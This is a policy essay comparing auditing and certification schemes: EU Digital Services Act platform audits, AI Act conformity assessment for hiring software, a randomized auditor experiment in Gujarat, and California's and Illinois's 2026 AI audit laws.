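The Commission also investigates platforms itself and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties, in part because X's advertising archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO had published its audit report on X shortly before, with no negative conclusion on any individual duty. BDO had withheld judgement on what the Commission was investigating, so the report doesn't contradict the decision, but anyone relying on the audit would have missed the faults that led to the fine. In July 2026 the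 Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

The Commission has since acted against all four services whose auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk in the first round:

| Service | Commission action in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AliExpress | Fined €550 million in July for failing to police the sale of unsafe or illegal products |
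| TikTok | Told in November to change its "For You" feed |
| Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary findings in December on scam advertisements |

The details come from Chávarri's *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress* (2026), Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The auditors withheld their conclusions because the Commission was investigating, so the match between those gaps and the Commission's cases is partly automatic. It still shows how little the audits contributed where the Commission saw serious problems. The Commission preliminarily found that the risk from scam advertisements on Meta's services had stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest this before any final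 decision.

These actions mostly concern risk rather than transparency. Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, puts total DSA fines at €870 million, 86 per cent of which fell on the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu.

### Who decides what compliance means

Before any of the audits came out, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* about the "standardising grip of traditional auditors". They feared that accounting firms would reduce ambitious methods for studying algorithms to their own routines, or that these methods would be lost through subcontracting and tight deadlines. If the same few firms audit nearly every platform, their habits can determine what counts as compliance in practice, without legislators' approval.

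The first two rounds largely support this. A few firms dominated the first round, used a general standard from their own profession and made similar statements about not judging algorithms. Their coalition also established the practice of withholding conclusions during investigations, which Albert notes the Commission hadn't formally addressed by December 2025.

The main answer to Terzis and colleagues is that the Commission isn't bound by an accounting firm's audit and can replace a weak benchmark with its own. In the first round of audits, EY accepted Meta's position that it could be "reasonably certain" a user was a minor only from the user's stated age. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under which self-declared age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with these guidelines.

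As a second check, Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, so they can ask questions that the auditor didn't. But the detailed rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, and according to KPMG, no researcher made such a request during the period covered by the second round of audits.

Both checks are real but slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took two years to issue its first fine. In the meantime, platforms need a working definition of compliance, and for most duties they and their auditors supply it. The Commission could shorten this period by writing more benchmarks and stating whether auditors may skip duties under investigation. On 4 December 2026 it began a six-week consultation on how well the DSA is working.

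### Why a complete disclosure can tell users little

Suppose a platform publishes the two main parameters of its recommender system, the chance that a user will comment on a video and the chance that the user will watch it to the end. It ranks videos by

score = a × chance of a comment + b × chance of watching to the end

Suppose a platform scores each video as *a* × (chance of a comment) + *b* × (chance of a full viewing). An angry political video has a 10 per cent chance of a comment and a 30 per cent chance of a full viewing. For a cooking video, the chances are 2 and 50 per cent. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the cooking video ranks higher, with a score of 0.52 against 0.40. If the platform raises *a* to 10, the political video ranks higher, with 1.30 against 0.70. The list of parameters is the same in both cases, and an auditor could confirm that it matches the code, but users would see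 very different feeds.

KPMG found no negative conclusions on recommender systems in the second round of audits, yet many platforms still gave too little detail on how they weight and prioritise the parameters. Publishing the weights would help researchers more than ordinary users, because the weights are applied to probabilities predicted by learned models, which are themselves hard to explain.

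A disclosure can also be present but wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the reasons TikTok gives users for showing them a video. For accounts that had never commented, TikTok explained 34 per cent of the videos with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checks that each video has an explanation would miss these errors.

FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions, which is more than most auditors did. But a short, clear sentence such as "we show you videos we think you'll like" would score well even though readers learn nothing from it. A better test would be to have some users read the disclosure and predict what a setting will do to their feed, then compare their answers with those of users who hadn't read it. If the two groups do equally well, the disclosure hasn't taught its readers anything useful about the setting.

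## Product certification applied to AI: the EU AI Act

DSA audits examine platforms that are already running. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates AI systems before they go on sale, using methods from the law on products such as toys and lifts. The maker of a "high-risk" system must show that it meets the Act's requirements and then put the CE marking on it. Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, but its maker checks whether it complies, and doesn't have to do so until December 2027.

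### How EU product law works

Since 1985, EU legislators have generally limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. For example, a law might require that a lift can't fall freely, while a standard sets the strength of its cables.

The Commission asks private organisations to write a standard, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows this "harmonised standard" gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can choose not to follow the standard, but then has to justify its own solution.

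The manufacturer next carries out a conformity assessment, with or without a notified body, and signs a declaration before adding the CE marking.

### One hiring tool, from training data to CE marking

Under the EU AI Act, a company whose software reads CVs for warehouse jobs and ranks the applicants is a provider, and the employers that use the software are deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with this year's changes marked.

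Annex III of the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use. Article 6 exempts some listed tools, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their CVs is profiling, so employers can't avoid the law by giving a tool's score a little less weight, as they can in New York.

Article 10 requires the CVs used for training and testing to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The company has to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take "appropriate measures" against them. If most of its CVs came from men under 40, it would need to find out how the tool treats women and older applicants. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups.

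Testing for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data, which the GDPR protects. Article 4a of the AI Act lets a company use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The company must secure the data, delete them afterwards and not give other parties access to them. Read literally, that last condition would prevent an outside auditor from examining the records, though the company could run the auditor's tests and hand over the totals.

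Article 13 requires that employers be able to interpret the tool's output and use it properly. The company gives them instructions covering the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. Applicants get less information. The employer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the system played in the decision.

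The company also compiles a technical file that describes the design, the data and the test results. It then follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks that:

- its quality management system meets the requirements of Article 17
- the technical file shows that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems
- its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the file

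If the company is satisfied, it signs the declaration, adds a digital CE marking and registers the tool in a public EU database. It must keep the file for ten years, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the tool goes on sale. This is a first-party audit followed by a declaration, as with an American bicycle helmet. But the software company has to decide for itself how large a gap between men and women is acceptable, whereas the helmet maker tests against a limit set by someone else.

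### Which systems need a notified body

| System | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
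| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

The lack of standards matters most for biometric systems, because their providers can't choose self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, until there are suitable standards to apply. The maker of a hiring tool can assess itself even without such standards.

Notified bodies need a designation under the AI Act, and EU countries have been slow to set up the authorities that grant it. As a stopgap, bodies that already certify products such as medical devices may assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers will choose and pay the body that assesses their product, as PIP did for its breast implants.

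For AI built into a very large platform, regulators will start with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the DSA, so any gaps in those audits could carry over into their assessment of the AI.

### What the omnibus changed

The rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It amended the AI Act to postpone these rules by 16 months and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The legislators explained that standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance more expensive than they had expected.

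The omnibus left most of the duties for a hiring tool unchanged. Small and medium-sized providers can use a simpler form for the technical file. The permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias had covered only providers of high-risk systems. The omnibus extended it to employers and the makers of other AI systems, though the extension doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

The omnibus made larger changes for some products. It moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. It also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people.

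Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The changes do seem mostly cosmetic for the hiring tool, whose provider has 16 more months to meet almost the same requirements. The value of the delay depends on whether the standards are ready in time.

### One standard finished, the rest in draft

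The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025 in a request made in May 2023. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated this October.

The only harmonised standard so far is EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system. It has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of a suite of related standards, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still under development. Our software company can therefore follow a harmonised standard when organising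 its quality checks, but no such standard yet covers the bias those checks should catch.

In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on a draft if the public consultation, called the Enquiry, goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from that consultation would then wait for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that the fast-tracked drafts include those on datasets and bias, and that critics think the shortcut weakens consensus. An equality group could therefore find a serious fault in the bias standard and still see it published uncorrected.

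### Why "appropriate" is hard to standardise

To see why bias is harder to standardise than the strength of a ladder, imagine that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs. The tool shortlists 300 men and 210 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The company discovers that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women. It builds a second version without that input:

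| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | Shortlisted people expected to stay a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With employment gaps | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Without employment gaps | 270 | 240 | 0.89 | 76% |

People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether the company must use the second version. EU discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. An employer may use a criterion that disadvantages women if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, which courts judge case by case. A committee of engineers can require the company to measure both versions and record its reasons, but it is poorly placed to decide, for every job in Europe, whether four percentage points of staff retention justify the larger gap.

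The Commission's checklist makes the drafters' task harder because it requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard with a numerical limit could pass, but the committee would be making a decision about people's rights. The committee can avoid that decision by leaving the limit to the provider, but the standard may then fail the checklist. When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of their main complaints was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

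According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, the scope of the draft bias standard includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This kind of bias would be easier to test for, because the company defines what it doesn't want. But a company that is content with a ratio of 0.70 could choose not to specify it as unwanted. The final standard may well cover more than this, and illegal discrimination stays illegal whatever the specification contains.

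### Private committees and public rights

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the drafting committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

The European Commission replied that drafting standards is a private activity and that it has no power over a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work but cannot vote. The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

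The survey isn't conclusive, because an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, and the committee's membership list doesn't show who employs whom. Attending also takes time and money. The EU does fund some consumer and union participation, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 a year to the European Trade Union Confederation for all their work on standards, not just AI.

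The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Ombudsman found no maladministration on 25 November 2026. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a standard after the Commission approves it.

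These safeguards would work better if the Act itself set a limit on bias. The Commission can check whether a standard for lifts keeps people safe, because everyone agrees on what counts as a lift falling. To check a bias standard, it has to decide what "appropriate" means, because the legislators did not define it.

### When an update becomes a new product

A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change after sale that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. This exception resembles the FDA's advance approval of updates.

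This works well for a lift, which might get a new motor once in twenty years, but the software company may retrain its model every month. If each update lowers the impact ratio by 0.01, a tool that starts at 0.90 will be at 0.78 after a year. The company should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, not with last month's. Without a bias standard, it also has to choose its own limit for how much the ratio can change before it repeats the assessment.

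The problem is worse if the tool runs on another company's general-purpose language model. That company may replace the model with a new version that ranks the same CVs differently, and the tool's provider can hardly have planned for a change it didn't know about. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The provider can also insist on a fixed version of the model, but only while the supplier keeps that version available.

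An employer could become a provider by accident if it uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so the employer takes on the provider's duties, including the technical file. The chatbot's developer normally has to help with documents and access for testing. But under the amended Article 25, the developer is exempt from this if it has clearly specified that customers mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer without much of the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

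Design changes also determine whether the Act applies to older systems. If a provider sells even one copy of a hiring tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that type and model without a conformity assessment as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030. This rule spares companies from reassessing old products but gives them a reason to leave a flawed design alone, since a redesign that reduces bias could bring the tool under the full rules.

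### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies that want a certificate now can apply for one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply, including the developer of a language model, the vendor of a hiring tool or the employer that uses it. The organisation must set a policy on AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls and correct problems. A certification body then checks its records to see whether it does these things.

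Suppose our software company has a rule that it tests its model for bias every quarter and a manager reviews the results. The auditor asks for the last four reports and finds them all complete and signed. If every report shows an impact ratio of 0.60 and the manager accepted it, the company has still followed its rule. A good auditor might ask whether accepting that ratio fits the company's own policy, but the standard sets no minimum ratio.

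An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system (Article 17). The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a tool unfairly rejects older applicants and they never find out, it may pose little risk to the vendor's objectives but a serious risk to the applicants.

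EN 18286 is closer to the law, but it too is a standard for the organisation. A provider that follows it can presume that its quality management system meets Article 17, but must show separately that its data and model meet Article 10.

### The case for and against using product law

The AI Act uses the CE procedure, which companies and authorities already know, so the EU didn't have to invent a new kind of institution. A provider can assess its tool once and sell it in 27 countries. The Act puts the main duties on the provider, which has the model and the training data, while New York puts them on the employer. The EU's database will contain each tool's declaration and instructions, whereas New York has no register.

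National authorities will also be able to demand the technical file, the training and test data and, if other checks aren't enough, the source code. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies have a lower maximum. Providers may write the technical file more carefully if they know an inspector could read it.

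Under internal control, a provider decides whether its own tool is good enough to sell. Independent review depends on inspectors asking for the files, which may happen years later or never. Complaints may not prompt many requests, because rejected applicants in Europe will find it as hard as those in New York to tell whether software treated them unfairly.

Requiring a notified body for every hiring tool would mean that someone other than the provider reads the file before the tool is sold. It would also require many more qualified assessors, and the EU has struggled to get even the existing system ready. The assessor would still have to decide what counts as "appropriate". Without a standard, it would probably accept the provider's own limit, as auditors often accepted the platforms' definitions under the DSA.

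The Act can both require too much, as Raposo complains, and check too little, as the critics complain. A provider may spend months on documentation without learning whether an impact ratio of 0.70 is acceptable. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by publishing worked examples for hiring that show which measures to report and which gaps would need a justification. Legislators could also require providers to include results for each group in the public database. The Act currently requires these results only in the instructions, and only "when appropriate". Researchers and equality bodies could then compare tools before anyone had settled on a limit for acceptable gaps.

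## Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat and the audit laws of California and Illinois

In most schemes so far, companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the pollution regulator instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and repeated some of their measurements. False reports fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. California and Illinois passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither adopted this arrangement.

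### Gujarat's audits before the experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtiest plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. An audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it could close plants or have their electricity cut off.

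But the plants hired and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. They estimated that the travel, sampling and laboratory work cost about 26,000 rupees, so an auditor who did everything properly would have lost money. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the board's review of the reports was mostly a formality.

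### How the experiment worked

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund that the researchers had raised.
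- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation, which shows how much readings vary between plants. They averaged the results across pollutants. For one measure of water pollution, the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the standard deviation was about 203. If an auditor reported 28 and the college then found 231, the score for that pollutant would be (28 − 231)/203, or −1.

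Checking one reading in five is enough to make regular cheating risky. Suppose an auditor makes 15 visits a year and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of a repeat check. The chance that at least one visit is checked is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 96%

An auditor who invents one reading will probably get away with it, but one who invents them all almost certainly won't.

### What happened to false reports

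Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still chose their own auditors. These are the results there for particulate matter, or fine dust and soot, from the plants' boilers:

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors seem to have invented figures low enough to pass and high enough to look plausible. Their readings clustered just under the limit, and the repeat checks showed no such cluster. Real readings could cluster there if plants spent only as much on filters as they needed to comply, but then the repeat checks would have shown the same pattern.

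Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the repeat readings at these plants were within the limit, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. Under the new system, that gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still reported some false readings. For particulate matter, 39 per cent of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

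In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. When they compared each firm with itself, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system.

This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that incentives alone can corrupt an audit. Both groups had the same pollution limits and measurement methods, and some of the same auditors. The auditors often weren't using the instruments they had, so better ones wouldn't have helped.

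### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

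The size of the effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the worst polluters, probably because the board punished them hardest. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

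Honest audits therefore reduced pollution where a bad result had consequences. New York's law on hiring software doesn't require an employer to do anything about a low impact ratio, so better auditors alone might not change how employers hire. The new system in Gujarat also didn't persuade more plants to take part. In a typical year, about three in ten plants in each group filed no audit report, despite the possible penalties.

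### Why the parts can't be separated

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the changes to depend on each other. If auditors had received higher fees without any checks, they could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plants. If the colleges had repeated readings but plants had chosen their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still have won business.

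Two results suggest how individual parts of the new system affected auditors. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, if nothing else changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently faced a surprise check at a plant outside the new system also began to report more accurately at such plants, though Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative.

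Neither clue isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. The experiment is good evidence for the whole package, but it doesn't show how much a government would gain if it only took the choice of auditor away from companies.

Auditors seem to have cared about more than money. In the second year, an auditor who did the work and earned the top fee kept about 26,500 rupees (52,500 − 26,000). One who invented the readings and received the lowest fee kept up to 35,000. On these average figures, cheating still paid better in the short run. Auditors may have worried about losing their place in the scheme or their licence, and the repeat checks made both more likely.

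Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, plants now pay a fixed price and software picks the auditor, so that officials can't influence the choice either. J-PAL doesn't mention repeat checks or bonuses in the statewide scheme. If the state left them out, the experiment's results may not fully apply to it.

The cost needn't be an obstacle. The researchers tentatively estimated that the experimental system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They also measured effects over only two years, and the colleges and auditors might have learned to collude over a longer period.

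### Could repeat checks work for AI?

A repeat check needs a correct answer to compare with. Hiring audits in New York have one, because a second auditor can take the same records and recalculate the impact ratio. The State Comptroller's staff did something similar when they rechecked audits that the city had already reviewed. A regulator could do this every year for a random fifth of the audits. Companies would have to keep the records. For tests of the software itself, they would also have to keep the version that the first auditor examined, because a model, unlike a factory's chimney, may no longer be there ten days later.

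Gujarat's bonuses for accuracy would be harder to copy. If two honest auditors disagree about whether a company has done enough to reduce a risk, neither answer can be used to measure the other's error, and paying them to agree could lead them to give the conventional answer. The bonuses suit audits of counts and error rates, but would work badly for the vaguer duties in the EU's Digital Services Act.

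### California's independent verification organisations

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also have procedures for suspending auditors, for instance if they misrepresent their findings.

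| | Gujarat experiment | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company need an audit? | Yes | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The company may pay, at market rates |
| Can the fee depend on a favourable result? | No | No |
| Does someone repeat part of the audit? | Yes, 20% of readings | The law doesn't require it |

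The ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but an auditor can still lose future work by failing a client. Suppose an auditor charges $200,000 per annual audit, whether the company passes or fails. The auditor would earn $1 million if the company hired it five years in a row, but might lose $800,000 of that by being strict in the first year and not being hired again.

California's law also leaves much of the standard to the auditor. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed the commission. Under the final law, an auditor applying for approval proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers them when deciding whether to approve it. Companies may therefore be able to look for an easy test as well as a lenient auditor, unless the agency rejects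 weak methods.

### How much legal protection should an audit give?

SB 813 began as a much more generous offer to developers. The first draft, from March 2025, would have let California's Attorney General approve private certifiers. According to Sen. McNerney's office, which introduced the bill, their standards would be voluntary, but developers who met them could receive legal protection. The legislature weakened that protection in stages:

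| Version | What an audit or certificate would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage, unless the harm was intentional |
| May 2025 | Make the court presume that the developer took reasonable care, unless there was evidence to the contrary |
| January 2026 | No special protection listed |
| Final law, September 2026 | Count as evidence, without settling the case |

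The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that the first version of the bill gave "near total immunity". It described a company that buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't hold the company or the developer liable. The protection would also have given the company a reason not to investigate problems, because its knowledge of them might help to prove intent.

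The committee also feared a "race to the bottom" among certifiers competing for clients. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself. Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that independent experts could keep standards up to date. That is a good argument for using outside experts, but it doesn't justify taking away a victim's right to compensation for careless conduct.

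The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that developers didn't need a new defence to benefit from a good audit. A court deciding whether a company was careless can already consider whether the company followed a sound industry standard. If the standard was poor, the company shouldn't be able to use it to defeat a claim.

The committee's amendments replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a court would start by assuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but the injured person could overcome this assumption with contrary evidence. In the driverless car example, records showing that the developer had known about the fault could have helped the family overcome the presumption. The presumption covered only developers, so the company operating the cars would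 no longer have been protected.

By January 2026, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed the presumption among the bill's provisions. TechNet, an industry group, now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the amendments that introduced the final wording, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim. The wording applies to claims that an AI system "caused harm", which seems broad enough to include a claim by a job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring tool.

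The final version probably gives companies a better reason to choose a careful auditor. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages over the next few years. If any certificate defeats those claims, the developer will want the one that is easiest to get. A strict auditor's report is worth more if a jury can ask how thorough the audit was. But weak protection may also mean that few developers bother with a voluntary audit. Fathom's original plan would probably have produced more certificates, but less trustworthy ones.

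Colorado tried a different legal incentive in its 2024 law on "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs and loans. As originally passed, the law required courts to presume that a company had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination if it met the law's requirements. It also gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise followed a recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Rewarding companies for finding their own faults is a good idea, but accepting ISO/IEC 42001 is more doubtful because that standard sets no minimum impact ratio. Colorado's legislature postponed the law in 2025.

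### California's register of AI auditors

The second Californian law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

The rules on moving between auditor and client loosened as the bill progressed. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The committee said this was meant to prevent collusion.

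According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these bars were replaced by a rule that an auditor may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. There is also a ban on audits by anyone with a financial, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

An auditor can therefore ask a client for a job as soon as the audit ends. Even if they haven't discussed a job beforehand, an auditor who hopes to work for a leading AI company has a reason not to upset it. The general ban might still stop a company's recent employee from auditing it, but someone has to decide whether the relationship is close enough to matter, whereas the old rule only required checking two dates.

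One argument for the looser rule is that a strict ban could keep some of the best candidates out of auditing. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. But the legislature could have kept the ban on taking a job afterwards, which doesn't exclude anyone for past work.

Trade groups opposed the bill partly because they considered AI auditing too immature, with no comprehensive standards and no rules for auditors' professional conduct. That description is fair, but a register of auditors with rules on conduct is one way to start fixing these problems. Their objection is a stronger argument against compulsory audits, which neither of California's new laws requires of AI companies.

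### Illinois requires audits for catastrophic risk

Illinois does require audits under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law concerns catastrophic risk, not fairness, so a developer could pass the audit even if employers were using its model to reject women more often than men.

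The bill as passed covers developers of the most advanced models ("frontier developers") with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it every year. They must also hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law.

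The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job. Most auditors of hiring software can't expect that much access. The report must describe the company's internal controls, the audit's methods, the auditors' conflicts of interest and any important departures from the requirements. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the full report. The developer gives the public a high-level summary.

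But the developer writes the plan that the auditor checks, as Facebook did with PwC. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons but sets a very high threshold for concern. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test and followed its threshold without establishing that the threshold was safe. The law's value will depend partly on whether auditors also question the plan and on what the Attorney General does with their reports.

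OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, but a careful company might support even a strong bill so that its competitors face the same checks. A better test of the law would be whether a developer rehires an auditor who reported a serious failure the year before.

A bipartisan draft federal law, released in June 2026, would go further in overseeing auditors. A federal centre would license them, receive their findings and discipline those who broke the rules. Audits would take place twice a year. The developer would still hire the auditor but would have to choose a licensed one, and the centre could compare auditors' reports across companies.

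### Proposals for auditing the leading developers

In their January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers, with higher levels giving greater confidence in the findings. They recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The highest levels need technical methods that aren't ready yet. Labels like these would help readers distinguish a brief check from a much deeper investigation, since a developer that passes either can say it has been audited.

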